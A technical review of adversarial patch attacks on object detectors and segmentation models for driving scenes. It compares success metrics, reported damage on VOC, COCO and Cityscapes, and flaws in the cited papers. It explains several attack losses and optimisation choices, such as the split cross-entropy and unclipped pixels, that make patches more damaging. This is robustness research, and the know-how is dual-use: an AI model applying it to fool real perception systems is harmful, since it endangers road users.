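A targeted attack has to turn certain pixels into a chosen class and leave the others as they were, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds by causing any kind of error. A targeted attack can therefore succeed even when the overall error rate is low. One attack that Maag and Fischer tested adds faint noise to the whole image to delete pedestrians from the segmentation and preserve everything else. Its APSR, the share of pixels misclassified, is only about 15%, including the mistakes the model makes without an attack. Another attack tries to make the model output the segmentation of a different, randomly chosen street scene. Its APSR is about 50%, and Maag and Fischer suggest that this is low because the two scenes have road and sky in the same places, where the attacker's label is also the correct one.

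One remedy is to report the IoU of the attacked class alone. Rossolini's team did this for an attack that aims to make the model label road as sidewalk, optimised on one image at a time. The IoU of road fell from 0.97 to 0.00 on DDRNet, but only from 0.96 to 0.81 on ICNet. A low value means that the class has gone from the prediction, but doesn't show which class replaced it. In the toy scene, pedestrian IoU is 0.20 whether the model labels the missing pixels as road or car.

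To find out whether the attacker got the label they wanted, one has to compare the model's output with the attacker's target map. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compute mIoU against that map in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*. A high score therefore means the attack succeeded, whereas a high score against the true labels means the model segmented the image accurately. One of their models scored 74.57%, so its output largely matched what the attacker had specified. Another scored 5.86%, having mostly resisted the attack.

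The overlap with a target map also needs a baseline, because the target map may resemble the true labels. If the attacker wants all 50 pedestrian pixels in the toy scene to become road, the target map has 850 road pixels. The clean output matches 800 of them, so road IoU is 0.94 before any attack. Changing 40 pedestrian pixels to road raises it to 0.99, while pedestrian IoU against the true labels falls from 1 to 0.20. Yuan and colleagues avoid most of this problem in one of their two settings, where they replace every class in the true map with a class that doesn't occur in the image. A model that labelled the image correctly would score 0 against such a map.

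Nakka and Salzmann count pixels instead. Their targeted success rate is the percentage of pixels under attack that take the attacker's label, which is 80% in the toy example. The rate is exactly 90% for several of their networks, probably because Nakka and Salzmann stopped each attack at 90% success. We can therefore infer little from the remaining 10% of pixels about how well those networks resist. They checked the pixels not under attack separately, and more than 98% of those kept their label.

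"Attack success rate" has several meanings. For Cao's team it was the share of objects missed, for Nakka and Salzmann it is a share of pixels, and in *SwitchPatch* (2025) it is a share of test samples. *SwitchPatch* describes a patch whose effect changes when a trigger appears, such as coloured light or a nearby object. For segmentation, a sample counts as a success only if the labels match the attacker's goals with and without the trigger and partial IoU (PIoU) changes by at least 0.5. PIoU is the IoU between the object's true and predicted regions, calculated only over pixels inside an area the attacker chooses. This keeps thousands of unaffected pixels from diluting the score, but it also excludes damage outside that area.

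In the *SwitchPatch* results, a high PIoU seems to mean that the attack failed for detection but succeeded for segmentation. With the trigger present and the attack active, the detector YOLOv3 has a PIoU of 0.142, as expected when an object has vanished. The segmentation model DeepLabV3 has a PIoU of 0.862 under an attack that succeeds 93% of the time. If this also measured overlap with the object's true region, a value this high would mean that the attack had failed. The segmentation figures probably measure overlap with the attacker's intended output, although the paper gives a single definition for both tasks.

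### What the mean hides

In the toy scene, labeling pedestrians as road gives an mIoU of 0.72 and labeling them as cars gives 0.66, so the second error counts as worse. The first is presumably more dangerous, because a driving system would brake for a car in its path but keep driving over what it classifies as empty road. The formula distinguishes between confusions only by how common the classes are, regardless of how much harm they could cause.

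Mean IoU also doesn't depend on how the errors are spread across a dataset. In a dataset of 100 copies of the scene, a patch might change 40 of the 50 pedestrian pixels in every copy, or all 50 in 80 copies and none in the other 20. Either way, 4,000 pedestrian pixels are lost and the mIoU is 0.72. Rossolini and colleagues introduced their adversarial effect measure because, they write, mIoU does not properly capture how well an attack works on individual images.

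Mean intersection over union also does not show where in an image the errors are. Forty wrong pixels could be a rim around the patch, a whole person on the far side of the street, or a thin outline missing from several people who are all still recognisable. Papers usually include example segmentations as well, which show the position of errors well but only for a handful of images.

### Scores that use position

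Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, put position into the score itself. For a single attack under a mask $M$, which is 1 at corrupted pixels and 0 elsewhere, their localized accuracy over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is

$$A_{\mathcal{P}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \; \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i(x') = y_i\right] \mathcal{P}_i(M),$$

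where $\mathcal{P}_i(M)$ is a weight that depends on where pixel $i$ lies relative to the mask. They use two sets of weights. One spreads the weight evenly over the pixels outside the corrupted area and measures how far the model stays correct there. The other spreads it over the pixels inside, where the model may be able to work out the right label from the surroundings. They consider the inside score more useful for natural faults such as glare, since an adversarial attack can easily make the model mislabel the whole area it covers. These are scores of pixel accuracy, though the paper notes that mIoU would fit the same scheme.

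Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also argue that testing with a single attack makes a model look more robust than it is. A region that keeps its labels under one attack may lose them under another that targets it, so they run several attacks in turn, each aimed at the regions that the earlier ones left intact. An error map from one patch therefore shows only where that patch caused errors, and the other regions may still be vulnerable.

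Neither their two scores nor PIoU measures how far an error lies from the patch. Nakka and Salzmann studied distance through the design of their experiment, keeping the noise at least 50, 100 or 150 pixels from the objects under attack and calculating one score for each setting. The weights in the 2025 formula would allow a more direct measure. One could give equal weight to all pixels between, say, 100 and 200 pixels from the edge of the patch and none to the rest, then repeat this for the next ring outwards. This would produce a curve of accuracy against distance, which could be compared with the curve for a random patch.

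## Reported damage to detectors on Pascal VOC

In 2018, Liu and colleagues put a patch of 20 × 20 pixels in the top-left corner of the Pascal VOC 2007 test images, and the mAP of Faster R-CNN fell from 75.1 to about 1. In 2019, Saha and colleagues put a patch with twenty-five times as many pixels in the same corner, and the mAP of YOLOv2 fell from 76 to 55, less than a third of the earlier drop. The choice of detector can't explain much of this difference, because YOLO's mAP also collapsed under the 2018 attack. The two teams differed in how they constrained the patch, what they optimised it for and which errors they counted.

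### DPatch

Liu's team began their 2018 work on DPatch by pasting Brown's toaster patch into photographs, and found that Faster R-CNN still recognised all the objects. They attributed this to the number of decisions an attacker has to corrupt, because a classifier makes one per image while Faster R-CNN classifies about 20,000 candidate regions. Their evidence was an illustration rather than a measurement, but newer figures are consistent with it. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not optimised for detection lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 36.9 to 33.6 and that of YOLOv8 from 36.7 to 33.4 on COCO, a larger collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes. A patch made for a classifier seems to leave most of a detector's output unchanged, as Brown's team guessed.

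To attack the detector directly, Liu's team used the loss that detectors are trained with, which penalises wrong boxes and wrong labels together. In ordinary training, this loss compares the output with a list of all the true objects in the picture. For a targeted DPatch, the list has a single entry, the patch:

$$\hat{P}_t = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[L\big(A(x, s, P);\, y_t, B_t\big)\right].$$

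Here $A$ pastes the patch $P$ into image $x$ at position $s$, $B_t$ is the box around the patch, and $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants, such as "tv". The loss is close to zero if the only detection is a television at the patch. Detecting a real object raises the loss.

The paper is less clear about the untargeted version. Its formula maximises the loss against the true objects, but its training procedure again treats the patch as the only ground-truth box, now with the label 0. Person is labelled 15, its position in an alphabetical list of the twenty classes, so 0 presumably means none of them.

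The last column of the results table is the mean of the twenty class scores, where the paper prints them, and should equal the mAP.

| Patch | Detector | Clean mAP | Printed mAP with patch | Mean of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Faster R-CNN | 75.10 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Target "tv" | Faster R-CNN | 75.10 | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| Target "cow", 20 × 20 | Faster R-CNN | 75.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
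| Target "cow", 80 × 80 | Faster R-CNN | 75.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Target "bike", in the corner | Faster R-CNN | 75.10 | 25.14 | 25.41 |
| Target "bike", random position | Faster R-CNN | 75.10 | 25.51 | 25.51 |
| Target "boat" | Faster R-CNN | 75.10 | 33.50 | – |
| Trained on YOLO | Faster R-CNN | 75.10 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Untargeted, trained on COCO images | Faster R-CNN | 75.10 | 28.00 | – |
| Untargeted | YOLO | 65.70 | 0.00 | 3.40 |
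| Targeted | YOLO | 65.70 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Trained on Faster R-CNN | YOLO | 65.70 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Untargeted, trained on COCO images | YOLO | 65.70 | 24.34 | – |

Three of the printed means are wrong, and the text also wrongly gives the untargeted result on Faster R-CNN as 0 when the table has 2.90. The 0.98 would be about right if one of the three class scores of 9.09 had been left out, and 25.14 looks like 25.41 with two digits swapped. Even with these errors corrected, most of the patches make detection fail almost completely.

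The choice of label made the biggest difference. After the same 200,000 training iterations, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 0.38 with a "cow" patch and 33.5 with a "boat" patch. Liu's team noticed that the bounding-box loss converged easily for "tv" and slowly for "bike" and "person". They seem to have compared one patch per label, so some of the spread may be due to chance in the optimisation.

Patch size made almost no difference, with a patch sixteen times larger in area lowering mAP by only another 0.09 points. The paper presents this as confirmation that larger patches do more damage, but the smaller patch had already brought mAP down to 0.38, which left almost no room for a further drop. Enlarging the "boat" patch would have been a better test. Position made no difference either, as the two "bike" rows show.

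Results for the "bike" patch help separate the effect of phantom boxes from that of lost objects. With this patch, the AP for bicycles is 0.03, while the other nineteen classes average 27. Only 250 of the 4,952 test images contain bicycles, so if the detector reports a phantom bicycle in nearly every image, bicycle AP stays below 10 even if it finds every real one. Phantom bicycles don't lower the AP of other classes, though. Those nineteen classes averaged 75 without the patch, so most of their fall must come from objects that the detector lost, or that it still found but with too little confidence to outrank false boxes of the same class. Liu's team also counted where the candidate regions lay, and found that they were spread over the whole image without a patch but gathered in the corner containing the patch when there was one.

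The patch trained on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's score to 0.02, lower than either patch trained on YOLO did. Patches usually lose strength on a network they weren't trained on, but this one gained some, which suggests that it didn't depend on anything peculiar to one detector.

### Pixels brighter than white

The patches probably transferred easily, and worked regardless of size, because Liu's team never clipped their pixel values. A network's first layer multiplies pixel values by weights and adds them up, so a pixel with the value 50 contributes fifty times as much as a white pixel, which has the value 1. A small patch of such pixels could swamp the features of almost any convolutional network. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report the values its patches reached.

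Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, tested DPatch with and without clipping. They used YOLOv3 on COCO, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the VOC scores. YOLOv3 scored 55.4 on clean images. An unclipped DPatch of 120 × 120 pixels in the corner lowered the score to 9.2, while a clipped one lowered it only to 39.6. They describe the clipped DPatch as only marginally better than a random image.

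Clipping accounts for only part of the 30-point difference between those two scores. In the clipped test, Lee and Kolter also moved the patch around the image, rotated it, shrank it to as little as 80 × 80 pixels and changed its brightness. It is harder to optimise a patch that works under all these changes.

They also think DPatch uses the wrong loss. YOLO assigns each true object to the grid cell that contains its centre. If the patch is the only true object, one cell dominates the loss, and once the detector recognises the patch there, reporting other objects adds little to the loss. They often saw the detector find the patch with high confidence and keep its other detections. Their own attack keeps the true objects as the reference and maximises the loss against them, so every cell that overlaps a real object contributes. The formula for the untargeted DPatch describes the same approach,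 but Liu's team did not train the patch that way. With clipping and all the transformations, their attack brought YOLOv3 to 13.8. Without clipping, and with the patch in the corner, it brought YOLOv3 to 0.25.

At a confidence threshold of 0.001, Lee and Kolter's patch lowers mAP from 55.4 to 13.8, a drop of about three quarters. At a threshold of 0.5, it lowers mAP from 40.9 to 7.2, a drop of a little over four fifths. Their summary of the result, a fall from 55.4 to single digits, combines the clean score at the first threshold with the patched score at the second.

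The patch came to look like zebra stripes, and zebra has the lowest AP of any class under attack, 1.27 at the low threshold. The detector probably classified the patch as a zebra, which is the effect Brown's team predicted. But zebra is only one of 80 classes, so it can account for at most 1.25 of the 41.6 points lost.

### Blindness to one class at a time

Saha et al. trained a separate patch to hide each object class, clipped the patches' pixel values, and removed false detections at the patch before scoring. Patches optimised on single images lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 76.04 to 55.42, and universal patches lowered it from 76.85 to 56.24.

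YOLOv2 scored 76.33 with a white patch in the same corner and 76.20 with random noise, both slightly above its score without any patch. The patch covers none of the objects counted in the score, and hiding a corner of the scene evidently does not hurt YOLOv2's detection. The whole 20-point drop therefore comes from optimising the patch.

Behind the mean, the classes differ enormously:

| Class | Fall in AP, per-image patches | Fall in AP, universal patches |
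|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 34.2 | 49.6 |
| Train | 35.3 | 45.5 |
| Bird | 31.1 | 37.5 |
| Car | 17.6 | 19.2 |
| Person | 15.8 | 10.2 |
| Bottle | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| Dining table | 5.1 | 0.3 |

The universal patch cut the aeroplane score by more than half but did not change the score for dining tables. Some of this difference is noise, since only 68 test images contain aeroplanes, but sampling is unlikely to explain a range of nearly 50 points. The score for people, the class that includes pedestrians, fell by half as much as the mean across classes.

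Universal patches did surprisingly well, matching patches tailored to each photograph, which should be stronger because each has only one image to deal with. But the tailored patches had far less training. Saha's team allowed at most 250 updates per image, whereas a universal patch received ten updates on each training image in each of 100 passes, or 36,000 updates in total for sheep and 643,000 for people. The figure of 55.42 for per-image patches is therefore a poor guide to the most damage a corner patch can do.

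Making the detector assign objects to a chosen class proved harder than hiding them. For each class, the team took 500 images without that class, relabelled every object in them as belonging to it, and optimised a patch to make the detector predict the false labels. After 2,000 iterations per image, mAP on these labels had risen from 0 to 18.6. Complete success would have raised it to about the clean score.

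They also attacked YOLOv2, still trained on VOC, on street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. The AP for cars fell from 59.0 to 31.8 and for people from 51.7 to 34.2. Both falls are larger than on VOC. The corner of a KITTI image usually shows no cars or people, so the patch disturbed objects at some distance here too. (YOLOv2 lost less on VOC when the team retrained it to rely less on context.)

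### Near-total damage with valid pixels

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports a patch with valid pixels that damages a VOC detector much more than Saha's does, which suggests that clipping is not the full explanation. The paper proposes a defence that finds the patch and paints over it, but it also gives scores for an undefended Faster R-CNN trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 and tested on VOC 2007. The attack is masked PGD (projected gradient descent), which adjusts the patch step by step to raise the detector's loss. The patches measure 120 × 120 pixels and are placed at random.

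| Faster R-CNN on VOC 2007 | AP, IoU above 0.5 | AP, IoU above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.4 | 52.6 |
| Under attack | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| Under attack, patch area painted over exactly | 68.8 | 44.4 |

The attack lowers the score by 65.5 points at the usual VOC threshold. The last row is a baseline for occlusion, in which hiding the area without the adversarial pattern lowers the score by 7.6 points, so the pattern accounts for the other 58. Xu's team also tested a tighter limit on the attacker than clipping. At a strength of 0.3, no pixel could change by more than 0.3, so the patch altered the picture beneath it without fully replacing it.

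Some other difference must explain the gap between this result and Saha's 20 points. Both attacks optimised a new patch for each image, and Xu's used fewer steps (100 against 250). But Xu's team attacked the detector's whole loss, covering all classes and boxes, while Saha's lowered a single class score. Xu's team also let the patch overlap objects and counted every false box, including those on the patch. The two teams used different detectors as well. No experiment changes these conditions one at a time. Judging by the painted-over images, occlusion can account for only a few points. When Saha's team attacked objectness instead of the class score, mAP fell by 17.5 points rather than 20.6. Counting the false boxes is therefore a likely cause of the gap, along with attacking the whole loss at once.

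Lee and Kolter's attack supports this reading. It also used valid pixels, the whole loss and ordinary mAP, and it removed most of the score even though it used one patch for all images. The 20-point drop is best read as a measure of whether a patch can hide objects of one class without touching them, and the larger drops as a measure of the damage a patch can do when any kind of error counts.

In all these digital tests, the detector receives exactly the pixels that the attacker chose. When Xu and colleagues saved the attacked images as JPEG files, AP recovered from 10.9 to 48.1. In Saha's tests, blurring the patched images raised mAP from 56.2 to 71.5. When the team then included the blur in the optimisation, the new patches brought mAP back down to 53.3.

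### Patches on the objects

Patch attacks on detectors are now rarely tested on VOC. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks and defences now mainly use COCO and INRIA-Person, a set of pedestrian photographs, and most of that work places the patch on a person. An exception is *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, by Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They optimised one patch on INRIA images against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, then tested it on VOC and COCO. They placed the patch at the centre of every detected object, scaled to that object's size.

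On VOC, their scores for unoptimised patches and for three attacks are:

| Patch | YOLOv5 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 47.4 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 45.3 |
| Grey | 48.0 | 49.3 | 35.9 | 44.4 |
| White | 40.5 | 43.8 | 32.6 | 39.0 |
| T-SEA | 21.9 | 32.8 | 26.9 | 27.2 |
| AdvPatch | 18.6 | 28.8 | 26.1 | 24.5 |
| AdvAD (their attack) | 19.2 | 26.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 |

The paper defines the strength of an attack as the drop from the clean score but doesn't report the clean scores. If they were near the usual 70 to 80, most of the drop comes from covering the middle of every object, and a plain white patch would cause much of the damage. Optimising the patch adds 16 points to the damage compared with a white patch and 23 compared with noise. In Saha's corner placement, the same unoptimised patches don't lower mAP at all, so a drop in mAP alone is very weak evidence of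 how well an attack works when its patch covers the targets.

AdvPatch, which dates from 2019 and which Zhu's team trained on YOLOv5, does slightly more damage to that detector than the team's new patch. The new patch leads AdvPatch by 3.4 points on Faster R-CNN, one of the two detectors the team optimised it against, and by 2.5 points on SSD, a single-stage detector they did not use to train it.

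### Newer detectors

Zheng's benchmark covers far more detectors, but only one class, people. It reports AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over the attacks, with no defence in place. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for a single attack, TriPatch, on several of the same detectors. TriPatch is trained to lower the confidence of boxes around people, push those boxes off their targets, and interfere with non-maximum suppression. In both columns of the table, the attacker trained each patch on the detector under test.

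| Detector | Person AP, mean over the benchmark's attacks | mAP under TriPatch, INRIA |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 21.7 | 0.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.4 | 12.0 |
| YOLOv4 | 40.0 | 18.9 |
| YOLOv5 | 46.0 | 6.2 |
| YOLOv7 | 65.1 | – |
| YOLOv8 | – | 7.4 |
| YOLOv9 | – | 7.0 |
| SSD | 16.6 | – |
| CenterNet | 14.7 | – |
| RetinaNet | 25.8 | – |
| Mask R-CNN | 28.9 | – |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.4 | 28.4 |
| Deformable DETR | 4.6 | – |

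In the benchmark, each generation of YOLO scores higher under attack than the last, but in TriPatch, YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 do worse than YOLOv4. Part of the rise in the benchmark may have nothing to do with robustness, because the scores are measured after the attack and a better detector starts from a higher clean score.

The detectors also cannot all have been tested against every attack, because 13 attacks on 11 detectors would make 143 combinations and the benchmark contains only 94 types of patch. The attacks vary widely in strength. Patches from two generative models, which look like natural images, left person AP at 71 and 73, while AdvPatch left it at 34. A detector tested against fewer of the weak attacks would therefore look more fragile than it is.

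Several patches at once do only slightly more damage than one. In the benchmark's tests with T-SEA, YOLOv3's AP was 32.2 with one patch, 29.8 with two and 27.1 with three.

TriPatch's scores look more dramatic partly because Yan and colleagues treat the detector's clean output as the truth, which sets the clean score at 100. They give no random-patch baseline, so their scores don't show how much of the fall comes from simply covering part of each person. On COCO the attack was more damaging still, with white-box scores between 0.4 and 11.3 on all eight detectors tested. (The paper's text claims the reverse, that the attack works better on INRIA.)

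A few papers score detectors more strictly. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), for instance, also reports AP only for people, but averages it over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. These scores are lower than VOC-style ones even without an attack, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above.

### Transformer detectors

Deformable DETR has the lowest score in the benchmark, 4.6, and is the only transformer among the eleven detectors. It builds on the detection transformer DETR, which outputs a set of objects directly, without non-maximum suppression. DETR's encoder uses attention, in which each position in the feature map gathers information from other positions, with weights that depend on the image. Attention could help an attacker, because a patch can influence distant positions in a single step, or it could help the defender, because the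 network can learn to give an irrelevant region little weight.

Unlike the benchmark, the earlier *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) found that a transformer detector, L-DETR, withstood all the tested attacks better than the other detectors did. It Made its patches with a black-box method, which doesn't use the detector's gradients, and required them to look natural. The benchmark's attackers had access to the weights. The two findings are compatible because a detector can be hard to fool by trial and error but easy to fool with gradients. The models also differ, and neither comparison isolates the effect of attention.

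*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) attacked DETR and its variants with standard gradient methods, which add faint noise and may alter the whole image. The detectors proved substantially vulnerable, and the paper concludes that attention gives no additional protection. The noise transferred well between DETR variants but only to a limited extent to Faster R-CNN. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) likewise reports that most attacks were designed for convolutional detectors and transfer poorly to transformers.

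A transformer detector may therefore look robust only because the patch in the test was made for YOLO. In the one direct measurement using a patch made for a transformer, the transformer did worst of all the detectors, but that result covers a single model and a single class, with no clean score for comparison. None of these experiments tested a transformer on Pascal VOC. As of August 2026, *Corrupting Attention* still calls the robustness of transformer detectors underexplored.

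## Reported damage to segmentation models on Cityscapes

Two studies from one research group in Pisa supply most of the detailed measurements of patch damage on Cityscapes. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) tested single patches on four segmentation models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. In the second study, Rossolini and colleagues repeated the tests on three of those models and added pairs of patches and targeted attacks. The first study concluded that segmentation models, unlike classifiers and detectors, are not easily corruptible, but its measurements support that conclusion much better for some models than for others.

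### A loss for the pixels that are still right

An attacker who wants a segmentation model to misclassify every pixel would naturally maximise the cross-entropy summed over all pixels. The loss at one pixel is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the true class. This loss has no upper limit, so it can keep rising at pixels that are already misclassified. Lowering $p$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 at such a pixel adds 4.6 to the sum without changing the label, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 at a correctly classified pixel adds only 0.4 but may flip the label.

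The gradient is also biased toward pixels that the model already mislabels. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's raw score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. Its size is 0.99 at a pixel where $p$ is 0.01, but only 0.01 where $p$ is 0.99. The pixels that the model labels correctly and confidently therefore contribute almost nothing to the update, even though the attacker still has to change them. In preliminary tests, Nesti and colleagues found that the mislabeled pixels outweighed the others.

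They split the loss in two. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}$ be the summed cross-entropy over the pixels outside the patch that the model still labels correctly, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}$ the sum over the other pixels outside the patch. The patch then moves in the direction

$$g = \gamma\, \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}\|_2} + (1 - \gamma)\, \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}\|_2}.$$

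Dividing each gradient by its length stops the larger one from dominating, so $\gamma$ alone sets the balance. Its adaptive value is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still correct. If the model starts with 95% of them right, the correct pixels get a weight of 0.95. Once the patch has made half of them wrong, the two groups count equally, and the optimisation puts more effort into keeping the wrong pixels wrong. (In both papers, the sentence explaining the formula swaps the two sums. The formula itself and the stated purpose of $\gamma$ agree with the version given here.)

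Nesti's team compared the losses on ICNet using a 200 × 400 pixel patch. When the patch had to work at varying positions and sizes, the new loss levelled off after about 25 passes through the training images, while plain cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200 passes, which took nearly six hours. With the patch fixed in place, every loss levelled off within ten passes, but the new one did more damage. The new loss beat cross-entropy at every tested value of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1, so treating the two groups of pixels separately seems to matter more than the exact weighting.

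### One patch or two

Both studies optimised universal patches on 250 random training images and tested them on all 500 validation images. At each step, the attacker added slight noise to the patch, rescaled it to between 80% and 120% of its size, and shifted it from the centre of the image by at most half its width and height. This is a mild form of expectation over transformation (EOT). The team limited the shifts because this made the optimisation more stable. As a result, the patches are universal across images but not across positions.

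The table gives the mIoU that Rossolini's team measured, first with a random patch and then with an optimised one, excluding the pixels under the patch. Each pair of patches has the same total area as the single patch in its column.

| Model (clean mIoU) | Patches | 2.1% of the image | 3.8% | 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet (0.78) | One | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.75 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.43 |
| | Two | 0.74 / 0.49 | 0.72 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.21 |
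| BiSeNet (0.69) | One | 0.67 / 0.48 | 0.67 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.22 |
| | Two | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.20 |
| DDRNet (0.78) | One | 0.77 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.53 |
| | Two | 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.35 |

The largest single patch measures 300 × 600 pixels. A random patch of that size lowers each model's score by no more than four points. Optimising the patch lowers the score by another 32 points for ICNet, 43 for BiSeNet and 23 for DDRNet. Quadrupling the patch's area a little more than doubles the damage to ICNet and BiSeNet, and about triples it for DDRNet.

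Dividing the same area between two patches, one in each half of the image, lowers the scores of ICNet and DDRNet more than a single patch does at every size. This fits the example images in Nesti and colleagues' supplementary material (2022), where a patch on either model distorts mainly the area around it, and two such areas cover more of the street than one. A single medium patch, however, lowers BiSeNet's score to 0.32, while two patches with the same combined area lower it only to 0.45. Rossolini's team suggest that the size of each patch matters more for BiSeNet than the number of patches. At the largest size, two patches leave BiSeNet with a slightly lower score than one does, but two random patches also lower its score more than one random patch, and the part of the drop due to optimisation is smaller with two patches (40 points against 43).

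All three models are designed to run fast, and they process context and fine detail along parallel paths. BiSeNet adds attention modules, and DDRNet exchanges information between its two branches at several points. The experiments here do not show whether those exchanges explain DDRNet's higher scores, because the models also differ in depth, training and backbone, and no experiment varies only one of these factors. The ranking also depends on how the attacker trains the patch.

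### Patches that stay in the centre

Nesti's team also optimised patches without EOT, keeping them at the centre of every image without transforming their appearance. They included a fourth model, PSPNet, which is too slow for real-time use. It pools features over large regions, up to the whole image, to give each pixel more context. Each table cell gives the mIoU with a random patch, a patch optimised with EOT and a patch optimised without it.

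| Model | 2.1% of the image | 3.8% | 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.70 / 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.38 / 0.28 |
| BiSeNet | 0.63 / 0.45 / 0.39 | 0.61 / 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.19 / 0.05 |
| DDRNet | 0.73 / 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.59 / 0.42 | 0.65 / 0.45 / 0.09 |
| PSPNet | 0.76 / 0.42 / 0.33 | 0.73 / 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.01 / 0.00 |

DDRNet keeps the highest score of the four when the largest patch moves (with EOT), but falls to 0.09 when the patch stays still (without EOT), well below ICNet's 0.28. Much of its apparent robustness therefore came from the attacker's failure to find one pattern that works under small shifts and changes of scale, so the scores with EOT are a poor guide to how far a patch of that size can lower DDRNet's score. That failure still matters in practice, because a real billboard never appears at exactly the same place and size. In the group's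 simulated streets, patches made without EOT did little more damage than random ones.

PSPNet has the highest clean score of the four models, 0.79, and does worst under attack. Its mIoU falls to 0.01 with a moving patch covering 8.6% of the image and to 0.00 with a fixed patch covering 3.8%. The supplementary material describes its segmentations as completely ruined. This might be because PSPNet pools over the whole image, which would let a patch directly affect predictions for distant pixels, but its backbone is also much deeper than a typical real-time model's, which could contribute.

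Random patches do more damage in this table than in the previous one. With the largest patch, ICNet scores 0.60 here and 0.75 in the later study. The gap between the studies grows with patch size, from 6 points to 8 and then 15. Nesti's team don't mention excluding the patch pixels from the score, and counting them would explain the gap. In the toy scene of 1,000 pixels, counting a patch of the same relative size as the largest one lowered the score by 16 points. If Nesti's team did count the patch pixels, their study understates the effect of optimisation, because the model already misclassifies most of the pixels under a random patch. The optimised patch lowers ICNet's score by 22 points from the random baseline in their study and by 32 in the later study.

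### A weaker result for BiSeNet

Labarbarie and colleagues report much less damage from the same attack, with BiSeNet falling from 69.00 to 44.59 at the same patch size. The Pisa group's scores for the largest patch are 0.19 and 0.22 with EOT and 0.05 without it. The two teams' clean scores agree, so they probably attacked the same trained model.

Counting or leaving out the patch pixels changes BiSeNet's score under the largest patch by only about three points, so scoring doesn't explain the difference. Labarbarie's team kept the patch at the centre of the image during both training and testing, which should have favoured a stronger attack. Their training wasn't obviously too short either, since their default schedule has 100,000 updates, while 200 passes over 250 images come to 50,000 image presentations.

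They used a different optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, and they describe the usual segmentation loss as approximately cross-entropy. If they trained the patch on plain cross-entropy, the attack had the weakness that the split loss was designed to remove. Patch sizes may also have been confused, since 44.59% is almost exactly the 0.45 that Nesti's team report for BiSeNet with a moving patch of 150 × 300 pixels. Neither explanation is certain. The lower scores are better evidence about BiSeNet itself, because a weak attack on a model doesn't rule out a strong one.

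### What an effective patch does to the features

Rossolini's team also looked for signs of the attack in the networks' activations. At the first layer where a model's parallel branches meet, they recorded the largest activation at each position of the feature map. They then added up the values that were abnormally high compared with the usual range on clean images. On BiSeNet, this sum perfectly separated the clean validation images from the patched ones for all three patch sizes, and larger patches gave higher sums.

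An attacker who knows about the check can train a patch to keep the activations in their normal range. The team tested this by adding a penalty on high activations to the attack loss and varying its weight. Patches trained with a heavy penalty were hard to detect but did little more damage to ICNet than random ones. Reducing the penalty made patches both more damaging and easier to detect. With this optimisation, patches caused widespread errors only when they drove the shared features far outside their normal range, though a better attack might avoid this.

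### Making one class disappear

In their targeted attacks, Rossolini's team tried to get road labelled as sidewalk, and to erase sidewalks, pedestrians or cars by getting each of their pixels labelled with the class of the nearest pixel of another kind. A pedestrian's feet might be labelled as road, for example, and the head as building. The team used two patches with a total area of 300 × 600 pixels, because a single patch rarely succeeded. The table shows the IoU of the attacked class before and after optimisation. The per-image figures are averages over 100 attacks, each on a different photograph.

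| Attack | Patch | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road to sidewalk | Per-image | 0.96 → 0.81 | 0.96 → 0.07 | 0.97 → 0.00 |
| | Universal | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.37 | 0.98 → 0.12 |
| Erase sidewalk | Per-image | 0.77 → 0.12 | 0.78 → 0.47 | 0.84 → 0.08 |
| | Universal | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.52 |
| Erase pedestrians | Per-image | 0.48 → 0.19 | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.26 |
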